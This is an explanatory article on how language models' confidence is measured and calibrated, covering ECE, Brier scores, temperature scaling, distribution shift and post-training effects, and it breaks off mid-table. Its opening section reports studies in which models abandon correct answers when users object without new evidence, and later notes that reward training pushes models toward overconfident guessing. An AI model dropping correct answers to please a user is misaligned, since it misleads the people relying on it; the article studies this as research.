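# Language model calibration on unfamiliar, rare and post-cutoff questions

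## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated?

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. A model can give an answer along with a confidence, which is its estimated probability that the answer is correct. The model is calibrated when these probabilities match how often its answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

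Calibration matters a good deal when a user disagrees with the model. In an example from *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for Brendan Canty's occupation and the model correctly answers that he is a musician. When the user says this doesn't seem right and asks whether the model is sure, it switches to "poet", although the user has given no new information. Across four sets of questions, three of the four small open models that Ma and colleagues tested abandoned between 50% and 74% of their correct answers when a user suggested a wrong one. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, abandoned 17%. Larger commercial models vary too. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers fell from 169 to 166 after the bare reply "You are wrong!", while GPT-5.2's fell from 133 to 114.

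Developers can train a model to keep its answers when users object, but this can also make it worse at correcting mistakes. When Ma and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking dataset, the rate at which it gave up correct answers fell by 33 percentage points, but the rate at which it fixed wrong answers when shown real evidence fell by 49 to 54 points. The model therefore needs a way to tell which answers to defend, and its own confidence is the natural choice. But a rule such as "keep the answer if confidence is above 90%" is only as good as the model's confidence on the questions users object to, which may be quite different from the questions used to measure its calibration.

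The confidence should probably also be measured before the objection. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) reports that models grow more overconfident in the second turn, after a persuasive message from the user.

### Four ways to read confidence

For an image classifier with a fixed list of labels, confidence is the probability assigned to the label it picks. Confidence is harder to measure for free text because different strings can give the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Researchers use four main methods to measure it.

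The most direct is token probability. A model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each a probability given everything before it. For a question $q$ and an answer made of the tokens $a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_n$, the probability of the whole answer is the product

$$\Pr(a_1 \mid q) \times \Pr(a_2 \mid q, a_1) \times \cdots \times \Pr(a_n \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1}).$$

Long answers get tiny products, so researchers often take the $n$-th root to make answers of different lengths comparable.

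Measuring confidence by agreement among sampled replies avoids the wording problem. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ask a model the same question 50 times, group the replies by meaning, and use the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies mean "Paris", confidence is 70%.

One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any chat model, including those whose makers hide the token probabilities, and it is the only one of the four methods that ordinary users see.

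The last method is a trained probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether its answer will be right. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on 10,000 trivia questions, using the activations from just before the model began its final answer.

A model's stated confidence and a probe's estimate can disagree about a single answer. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B which city was the UK's first European City of Culture, in 1990. The model answered York with a stated confidence of 85, and the probe gave the same answer 66.5%. The right answer is Glasgow, so both numbers were too high, and the stated confidence was further off.

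The methods disagree because each measures something slightly different. Token probability measures how likely a string is after a particular piece of text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept every answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The answers' accuracy therefore stayed the same, but average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

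Agreement between a model's samples measures how consistently it gives an answer, and a model with a misconception tends to repeat it. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, drew three extra samples for each of 100 trivia questions. All three samples matched the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and in two of the other model's eight. These counts are very small, though the effect is what one would expect.

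The confidence a model states is itself generated text. Xi and colleagues cite work by Kumaran in which stated confidence predicted whether a model would commit to an answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Stated confidence also tends to be high. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average stated confidence 25 to 60 points above token confidence for the same answers. A claim that a model "is 90% confident" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure of confidence it refers to.

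### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A single answer is either right or wrong, so checking calibration requires many answers. Researchers usually sort them into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Plotting accuracy against confidence gives a reliability diagram. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence.

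Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. With $N$ answers in $M$ bins, where bin $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ answers,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with 50% confidence and five with 90%.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
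| Low | 5 | 50% | 3 | 60% | 10 points underconfident |
| High | 5 | 90% | 4 | 80% | 10 points overconfident |

Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is $0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.10$. The overconfidence gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy over the whole set, is zero because both are 70%. The two bins' errors have opposite signs, so they cancel in the gap but not in ECE, which uses the absolute value of each bin's error. Errors within a bin can still cancel, which is one reason ECE changes with the choice of bins.

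The Brier score avoids bins altogether. Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 in a paper on verifying forecasts. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2.$$

The five answers at 50% contribute 0.25 each, the four correct answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each, and the wrong answer at 90% contributes 0.81, more than a third of the 2.10 total. Dividing that total by the ten answers gives a score of 0.21.

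### Calibrated, but no help in a dispute

Suppose a second model answers the same ten questions, also gets seven right, and states 70% confidence every time. Its ECE is zero, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell which three answers are wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses the same case to show that calibration is a property of a whole population of answers.

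The constant model lacks discrimination, which means its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant model scores 0.5, the same as a coin flip, and the first model scores 13/21, or about 0.62. Both have a Brier score of exactly 0.21, because the Brier score improves with both calibration and discrimination, and here the first model's better discrimination exactly offsets its worse calibration.

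Calibration is also distinct from accuracy. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 four-choice questions. They stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 82.7% correct, was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence, because its Brier score and that of the best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.6, both round to 0.103. The distinction is clearer in the five models that scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence, because several of them were reasonably accurate.

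In a dispute, the comparison is often narrower still, because the user proposes a different answer to the same question. Confidence is less useful for choosing between two such answers. Xi and colleagues' probe is good at identifying which questions Qwen3-14B knows the answer to, but its AUROC fell to 0.65 when they compared only right and wrong answers to the same question. Kim and Kang asked models to state their confidence in a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The models rated the correct answer only 5.6 points higher on average, and rated it lower in 22% of the pairs. High confidence may therefore mean that the model usually gets such questions right, but be weak evidence about whether the user's alternative is better.

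### Temperature scaling

Developers can correct a miscalibrated model after training. The usual method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced as a calibration tool in 2017 and which *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) still describes as arguably the most common one. A classifier first computes a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, for each option, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by one number $T$ before the conversion:

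$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

With two options scoring 3 and 0, the top option gets 95% at a temperature of $T = 1$ and 82% at $T = 2$. Most networks need a temperature above 1, which makes the probabilities less extreme. The top option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the true answers the highest overall probability on held-out questions, which weren't used in training.

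The method is crude but works remarkably well. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, it reduced one network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. But it cannot help a model tell its good answers from its bad ones. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that any rescaling that keeps confidences in the same order does not change AUROC.

The method also assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the training, held-out and later test questions all come from the same distribution. A value of $T$ that suits one mix of questions will not necessarily suit another. Even a change of prompt can spoil this kind of correction. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted to token confidence under one prompt did not carry over to another.

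### Calibrated on which questions?

A language model is calibrated with respect to a particular set of questions. The probability in the formal definition is an average over some distribution of questions, and Nakkiran and colleagues remark that their own version "depends crucially on the distribution". The phrase "a well-calibrated model" makes this easy to overlook, because it suggests that calibration is a property of the model alone.

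Xi and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B on four sets of short factual questions, using the same prompt and grading method for each.

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The model seems somewhat overconfident if tested only on TriviaQA, but its stated confidence is close to worthless on SimpleQA-Verified, whose questions are far harder for it. Its calibration errors are almost entirely from overconfidence, so accuracy plus ECE roughly equals its average stated confidence, which is about 91% on TriviaQA and 73% on SimpleQA-Verified. Confidence therefore fell by about 18 points while accuracy fell by 66. The probe, trained only on TriviaQA, stayed much better calibrated, though its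 error was about five times as large on two of the other three sets as on TriviaQA.

A model can even be underconfident on one set of questions and overconfident on another. When Nakkiran and colleagues had chat models reason step by step and measured confidence by how often the sampled answers agreed, the models were underconfident on grade-school word problems and overconfident on a set made up mostly of competition-level mathematics. A single calibration score for mathematics would not have shown these opposite errors.

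Developers rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most of what is known comes from researchers testing models on public question sets, which were not designed to resemble the answers that users dispute. If users mainly dispute answers in areas where a model is weak, an average over all its answers will make it look better calibrated than it is on the disputed ones.

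### Three kinds of unfamiliar question

A distribution shift is a difference between the questions used to train, tune or test a model and the questions people later ask it. Unfamiliar, rare and post-cutoff questions are all likely to involve such a shift.

The first is a question from a new domain or task. Xi and colleagues applied a probe they had trained on trivia questions to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The probe still tended to rank right answers above wrong ones, but its percentages no longer matched how often the model was right.

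A rare fact is one that seldom appears in the training data. Researchers usually can't count appearances, so they go by how well known the person or thing in the question is. Brendan Canty's occupation is an example. A question about it resembles those in PopQA, a dataset that includes many obscure people and works, on which the four models Ma and colleagues tested got between 22% and 35% right. The form of the question is familiar, since a model has answered "What is this person's occupation?" many times, though seldom about him.

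A post-cutoff question is one whose answer was settled after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains nothing, or almost nothing. A model with a 2025 cutoff cannot recall who won the 2026 World Cup. It can only forecast the answer or read it in material that someone supplies. The forecasting questions that Sarfati and colleagues use come with retrieved news articles for this reason.

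These kinds of question overlap. *Confidence Bench* includes a question about the colour of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. For a model with a 2025 cutoff, the question is both post-cutoff and very rare. Training a newer model on text from 2026 would probably enable it to answer the World Cup question but not the kiosk question.

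## Why can confidence be right on average and wrong on unfamiliar questions?

Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, partly through imitation of good replies and partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that people or automatic graders score highly. Developers don't usually train for calibration at either stage, yet many base models are well calibrated. The reason for this also explains where calibration is likely to fail.

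### Why pretraining produces calibration

Pretraining reduces the model's cross-entropy loss. For each token, this loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, which means that if something happens 60% of the time, a forecaster gets the lowest average loss by giving it a probability of 60%. The Brier score has the same property.

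Suppose a base model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, an example from Nakkiran and colleagues. If we treat each answer as either right or wrong, the average cross-entropy loss on these questions is 0.696. Lowering the confidence to 60% on all of them would reduce the loss to 0.673. This correction requires no new knowledge about any question's subject, so a long training run should already have made it.

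Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss, a condition they call local loss optimality. The idea comes from *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), which gives a proof for yes-or-no predictions. If the predictor gives a set of cases probability $v$, and the share that turn out to be "yes" is different, replacing $v$ with that share lowers the loss. If the two numbers are the same for every $v$, the predictor is calibrated and no replacement can help. A model can therefore be perfectly calibrated and still be far from the best possible predictor.

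The model must also be able to make the improvement. Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which logistic regression, a simple method that fits a single S-shaped curve, minimises a proper loss but is still badly miscalibrated because it cannot represent the correction. A deep network usually can, with a few extra layers. The loss also has to be low on new data. Older image classifiers, like those Guo and colleagues studied, fitted small training sets so closely that their training loss poorly predicted their loss on new images. Language model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises.

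Adjusting confidence is further complicated for a language model because it outputs probabilities for tokens, not for whole answers. To lower its confidence in "Paris" from 70% to 60%, it must lower the combined probability of every phrasing of that answer, starting with the first token. It can do this only if it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes anything, though it doesn't need to identify the right one. When it can make that prediction, Nakkiran and colleagues expect semantic calibration, meaning that confidence measured by agreement among samples is calibrated.

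They tested this by training small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, each model's distribution of final answers to grade-school math problems. The models whose answers were easy to predict were also the well-calibrated ones. Across more than 650 experiments with many models and four question sets, nearly all the base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. This is good evidence for the overall account, but only one of the argument's three steps has a full proof, and the step from "easy to learn" to "already learned" is an assumption.

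Local loss optimality must also hold on each set of questions separately. A model could have no easy improvements left on average while being overconfident on trivia and underconfident on arithmetic. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that each of their test sets resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining text, and that the model can easily tell which set a question belongs to. This seems plausible for trivia and arithmetic, which look very different. It is less obvious for questions about well-known and obscure people, which can be identical except for a name.

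### How post-training and reasoning break it

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of reliability diagrams in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the base model's accuracy closely followed its confidence, while the post-trained model's calibration was significantly worse. Newer models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU. It computed expected calibration error (ECE) from the token probabilities of all four options, including those the model didn't choose.

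| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

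Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. Average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.22. Post-training accounts for 0.13 of this increase, and the chat format, which labels each message as the user's or the assistant's, accounts for the other 0.03.

Reinforcement learning can cause this because its rewards are often not proper losses. Suppose a calibrated model answers A in 60% of its samples and B in 40%, and on questions like this each answer is right that often. If a correct answer scores one point and a wrong one scores zero, the model averages $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$ points, but it would average 0.60 by always answering A. The reward therefore pushes the model towards always answering A, and then its samples agree 100% of the time while its accuracy is 60%.

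Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, likewise attribute some of the damage to rewards that score answers only as right or wrong. Benchmarks also encourage guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty.

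If the type of loss causes the damage to calibration, post-training that keeps a proper loss should do less harm. Nakkiran and colleagues found some evidence of this when they compared three models built on Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained only to imitate good replies, which still uses cross-entropy, a proper loss, were better calibrated than a third version also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. This is only one family of models, but it suggests that the damage is avoidable. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a reinforcement learning method with an additional reward meant to make agreement among a model's samples track whether they are correct.

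Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, causes a different problem. On a hard mathematics problem, the model usually can't predict its final answer until it has done the working, so the condition for semantic calibration isn't met. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately and underconfident when they reasoned first. On grade-school problems, the most common answer after reasoning was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100% because some attempts gave other answers.

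Current assistants are post-trained and often reason before they answer, so the pretraining argument gives little reason to expect them to be calibrated. It also doesn't apply to stated confidence. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for a percentage for each option, average ECE was already 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained ones.

They also found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own message than when the same answer appeared in the user's. The average difference was between 16 and 27 points, depending on the confidence measure. A model that compares its own answer with a user's correction may therefore favour its own for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

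### Why calibration on one set doesn't carry over to another

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions $P$. People then use it on another set, $Q$, which contains the same questions in different proportions. Let $w$ be a question's frequency in $Q$ divided by its frequency in $P$. Let $R$ be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

To find the accuracy on $Q$ at some confidence $c$, take the answers in $P$ that have this confidence and count each one $w$ times:

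$$\text{accuracy}_Q(c) = \frac{E_P[wR \mid c]}{E_P[w \mid c]}.$$

By the definition of covariance, the numerator equals $E_P[w \mid c]\,E_P[R \mid c] + \text{Cov}_P(w, R \mid c)$. The model is calibrated on $P$, so $E_P[R \mid c] = c$. Substituting this in and subtracting $c$ from both sides gives

$$\text{accuracy}_Q(c) - c = \frac{\text{Cov}_P(w, R \mid c)}{E_P[w \mid c]}.$$

The left-hand side is the calibration error on $Q$, which is negative when the model is overconfident. The covariance is negative when the model is wrong more often on questions over-represented in $Q$ than on other questions *at the same confidence*. A shift towards harder questions therefore does not worsen calibration if the model's confidence falls as much as its accuracy.

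As an example, take 1,000 answers that a model gives with 80% confidence.

| | Familiar questions | Rare questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correct | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 40% | 80% |

The model is perfectly calibrated over the whole set. Suppose half the questions in $Q$ are rare. Rare questions rise from 20% of the total to 50%, so their weight is 2.5, and familiar questions fall from 80% to 50%, so theirs is 0.625. Accuracy on $Q$ is $0.5 \times 90\% + 0.5 \times 40\% = 65\%$, so the model is overconfident by 15 points. The formula gives the same result, because the average weight is 1 and the covariance is $0.65 - 1 \times 0.80 = -0.15$. If $Q$ contained only rare questions, the model would be overconfident by 40 points, even though its ECE on $P$ is zero.

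Recalibrating on $Q$ by lowering 80% to 65% would make the model's confidence right on average for the new mix, but 25 points too high for rare questions and 25 points too low for familiar ones. A better model would give 90% on the familiar questions and 40% on the rare ones, so it would be calibrated on any mixture of the two.

This stronger property, calibration within many groups at once, is called multicalibration. It works because the covariance in the formula can be written as $E_P[w(R - c) \mid c]$, which is zero if the model's errors average out after weighting by $w$. *HappyMap* (2023) describes a result by Kim and colleagues that uses this idea. A predictor that is multicalibrated for a class of weightings gives good estimates on any new set whose weighting belongs to the class, even without examples from that set. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) reports that such predictors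 do as well as the usual method of reweighting the data, and often better.

Pretraining should produce some multicalibration, because overconfidence on a recognisable group of questions also raises the loss. But the smaller the group, the less it affects the loss. In the example, separating rare questions from familiar ones would improve the Brier score by 0.04. If the rare questions were one in a thousand instead of one in five, and still 40% accurate at 80% confidence, the improvement would be about 0.00016. Large models do learn many small regularities, so they may avoid overconfidence on rare questions, but a good average score is very weak evidence that they do.

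### Three kinds of shift

The formula applies when the mix of questions changes but the model's chance of answering any particular question correctly stays the same, which machine-learning researchers call covariate shift. Moving from questions about well-known people to questions about obscure ones is roughly a shift of this kind, provided the original set included some obscure people. Moving from all of a model's answers to those that users dispute is roughly one too. If researchers know the weights, they can use the old set to estimate accuracy on the new one without grading any new answers. They usually don't know the weights, and as *HappyMap* points out, they can't estimate them without examples from the new set.

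Sometimes the questions stay the same but the right answers change, as with "Who is the prime minister of Japan?" This is called concept shift. Suppose a model is 90% confident on a set of questions about office-holders and gets 90% of them right. Two years later, 30% of the offices have new holders. If the changes are unrelated to which answers the model originally got right, and none of its wrong answers has become correct, its accuracy is now $0.9 \times 0.7 = 63\%$. Its confidence is still 90%, because the same model given the same text computes the same probabilities.

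Weights that depend only on the question can't describe this kind of shift. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) shows that a predictor is robust to it only if it is calibrated over groups defined by the question and the answer together. For questions about office-holders, this requires some information about which answers have changed, which the model lacks.

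A similar mismatch can arise in pretraining, which calibrates a model to its text and not to the truth. If most of the text repeats a misconception, a base model will repeat it with high confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore do not expect their argument to hold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Post-training can help with such questions. OpenAI reports that it greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA, though it harmed calibration on MMLU.

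The last possibility is that the new questions have no counterpart in $P$, as with questions about a company founded after the knowledge cutoff. The weight $w$ would then involve dividing by zero, and there are no old answers to reweight. A model perfectly calibrated on $P$ could get all of these new questions right or none of them. In practice, having only a handful of similar questions is nearly as bad. If 5 questions in a test set of 10,000 resemble the new ones, the estimate for the new set depends almost entirely on those 5 answers.

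The wording of a question can determine which kind of shift it involves. "Who is the prime minister of Japan?" may appear in the old test set with an outdated answer. "Who was the prime minister of Japan on 1 December 2026?" can't appear with a known answer in a test set from 2024. The same model can get both questions wrong for the same reason, but only the second contains a date that the model could use to lower its confidence.

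### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that one common type of neural network becomes more confident, rather than less, on inputs far from its training data. A ReLU network is built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

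If you multiply almost any input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions. There, the gap between the top score and each of the others grows in proportion to the input's distance from the origin, so the confidence approaches 100%. If there are two classes and the gap is half the distance, confidence is 73% at a distance of 2, 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this. With $T = 2$, the network in this example reaches the same confidence at twice the distance.

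The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that pixel values are bounded, but they still found high confidence on unfamiliar images in their experiments. A network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on random noise, though house numbers and noise don't belong to any of its categories.

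They then trained the network to give equal probabilities to all ten categories on noise, including noise altered to raise its confidence. Confidence fell to 10% on ordinary noise, the lowest possible with ten categories, and to 26% on house numbers. But on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training images but show other things, it was 76% before and after. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later added an extra output class whose probability dominates far from the training data. This prevents the behaviour in the theorem, but the guarantee applies only at extreme distances, not to inputs that resemble the training data.

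The theorem doesn't apply to modern language models. Their inputs are sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so nobody can scale a question up by a large factor. The models also rescale their internal activations at each layer and use operations, such as attention, that aren't piecewise linear. An unfamiliar question usually isn't far from the training data in the theorem's sense, since it consists of ordinary words in an ordinary order.

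The CIFAR-100 result is probably the better analogy. A question about an obscure musician looks much like one about a famous musician, just as a CIFAR-100 photograph looks much like a CIFAR-10 photograph. Pretraining penalises overconfidence only on the training text, so a model's confidence on anything else depends on how it generalises. It may well have learned to be less confident about unfamiliar names, but the training loss doesn't guarantee this.

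## How much does calibration worsen on new domains and tasks?

Researchers usually test calibration on new domains and tasks by training or fitting a confidence measure on one set of questions and checking it on another. In recent tests, expected calibration error (ECE) barely changed in the best cases and exceeded 0.75 in the worst. The increase in difficulty seems to matter at least as much as the change in subject.

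### Early evidence

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on copies damaged in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. The damage made the pictures harder to classify but didn't change their correct labels.

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the damage to the pictures increased. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean pictures, kept ECE low when the damage was slight. ECE rose a lot when the damage was heavy, though temperature scaling was still better than no correction. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks tended to work better than temperature scaling, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

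In a smaller experiment, they rotated handwritten digits or moved them sideways. The method that was least accurate on the normal test images had the best Brier score when the digits were heavily rotated or moved, so choosing a method by its accuracy on the normal test would have ruled it out.

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang trained a model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on mixtures of SQuAD and other datasets. The system could decline to answer. When it used the model's probabilities to decide, it could answer 48% of the questions at 80% accuracy. A separately trained calibrator raised the share answered to 56% at the same accuracy. The calibrator's training data included the model's results on some unfamiliar questions, which helped even though those questions came from a different domain than the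 test questions.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained language models to predict whether they could answer a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. The predictions partly generalized to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated on them.

### Training on mathematics, testing on facts

Many recent experiments train models' confidence on mathematics because a program can check the answers. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, had models state their confidence before reasoning and again after answering. Reinforcement learning rewarded the first number for being close to the model's success rate across its attempts at that problem, and the second for being close to 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Both rewards use squared distance, as the Brier score does, so they favour honest probabilities.

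Researchers trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems. They then tested the second number on new problems, on GPQA (a multiple-choice science exam), and on TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

| Test set | Accuracy, 7B | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Accuracy, 30B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 |
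| GPQA | 38.2% | 0.093 | 0.585 | 58.0% | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.082 | 0.809 | 57.0% | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.296 | 0.669 | 4.9% | 0.399 | 0.673 |

ECE was three to five times as high on TriviaQA as on mathematics, and more than ten times as high on SimpleQA. The mathematics figures are probably slightly too low, because the team used the same mathematics test to choose which version of each model to keep. The method still improved calibration a great deal. With ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, the 7B model's ECE was 0.211 on mathematics and 0.789 on SimpleQA.

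Good calibration on the training subject was a poor guide to calibration elsewhere. Finlay and colleagues also trained the 7B model with the two rewards swapped, so that each number was optimized for the other's target. This version was slightly better calibrated on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.024, but its calibration error on SimpleQA was 0.529, compared with 0.296 for the original version.

Their 30B comparison includes an even clearer case, a simplified version of an earlier method that asks for confidence only before reasoning. Its ECE on mathematics was only 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, close to chance. Its accuracy and ECE add up to about 80% on each of GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, so the model had apparently learned to report roughly 80% confidence on every question. This is nearly perfect calibration on mathematics, where it gets 83% of the answers right, but it gives an ECE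 of 0.756 on SimpleQA.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, compared more ways of measuring confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 mathematics problems, then tested it on five sets of mathematics problems and five sets of factual questions. It answered 64% of the mathematics problems and 31% of the factual questions correctly.

| Measure of confidence | ECE, mathematics | ECE, facts | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, facts |
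|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.339 | 0.612 | 0.723 | 0.612 |
| Token probability | 0.172 | 0.559 | 0.843 | 0.717 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.129 | 0.322 | 0.904 | 0.739 |
| Stated number, trained with a calibration reward | 0.105 | 0.354 | 0.857 | 0.666 |
| Small network trained afterwards | 0.120 | 0.176 | 0.876 | 0.651 |

ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. If a confidence measure's average had matched accuracy on the mathematics questions and stayed the same on the factual questions, its ECE there would have been at least 0.33. Token probability did worse than this because its average rose from 72% to 87% while accuracy halved.

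Ni and colleagues' own method did much better. It is a small "companion" network that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether each answer is right. It learns from attempts made throughout the model's training, including early ones, when the model fails more often. One version had an ECE of 0.103 on mathematics and 0.104 on facts. The network in the last row of the table has the same design and kind of training targets, but learned only from the finished model's attempts. Training on a wider range of failures may explain the difference.

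Although its average was steady, the companion was 13 points underconfident on WebQuestions, one of the factual sets, and almost 18 points underconfident on a set of competition problems. It also needs access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

### Corrections that make things worse

Training a model's confidence is expensive, so many developers prefer to correct it afterwards. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well one such correction, temperature scaling, transfers across datasets. They measured the ECE of four post-trained models on a mixture of multiple-choice exams, including MMLU. They then applied temperature scaling, once using data from Alpaca, a general question-answering dataset, and once using data from the exams themselves.

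| Model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, corrected using general questions | ECE, corrected using exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

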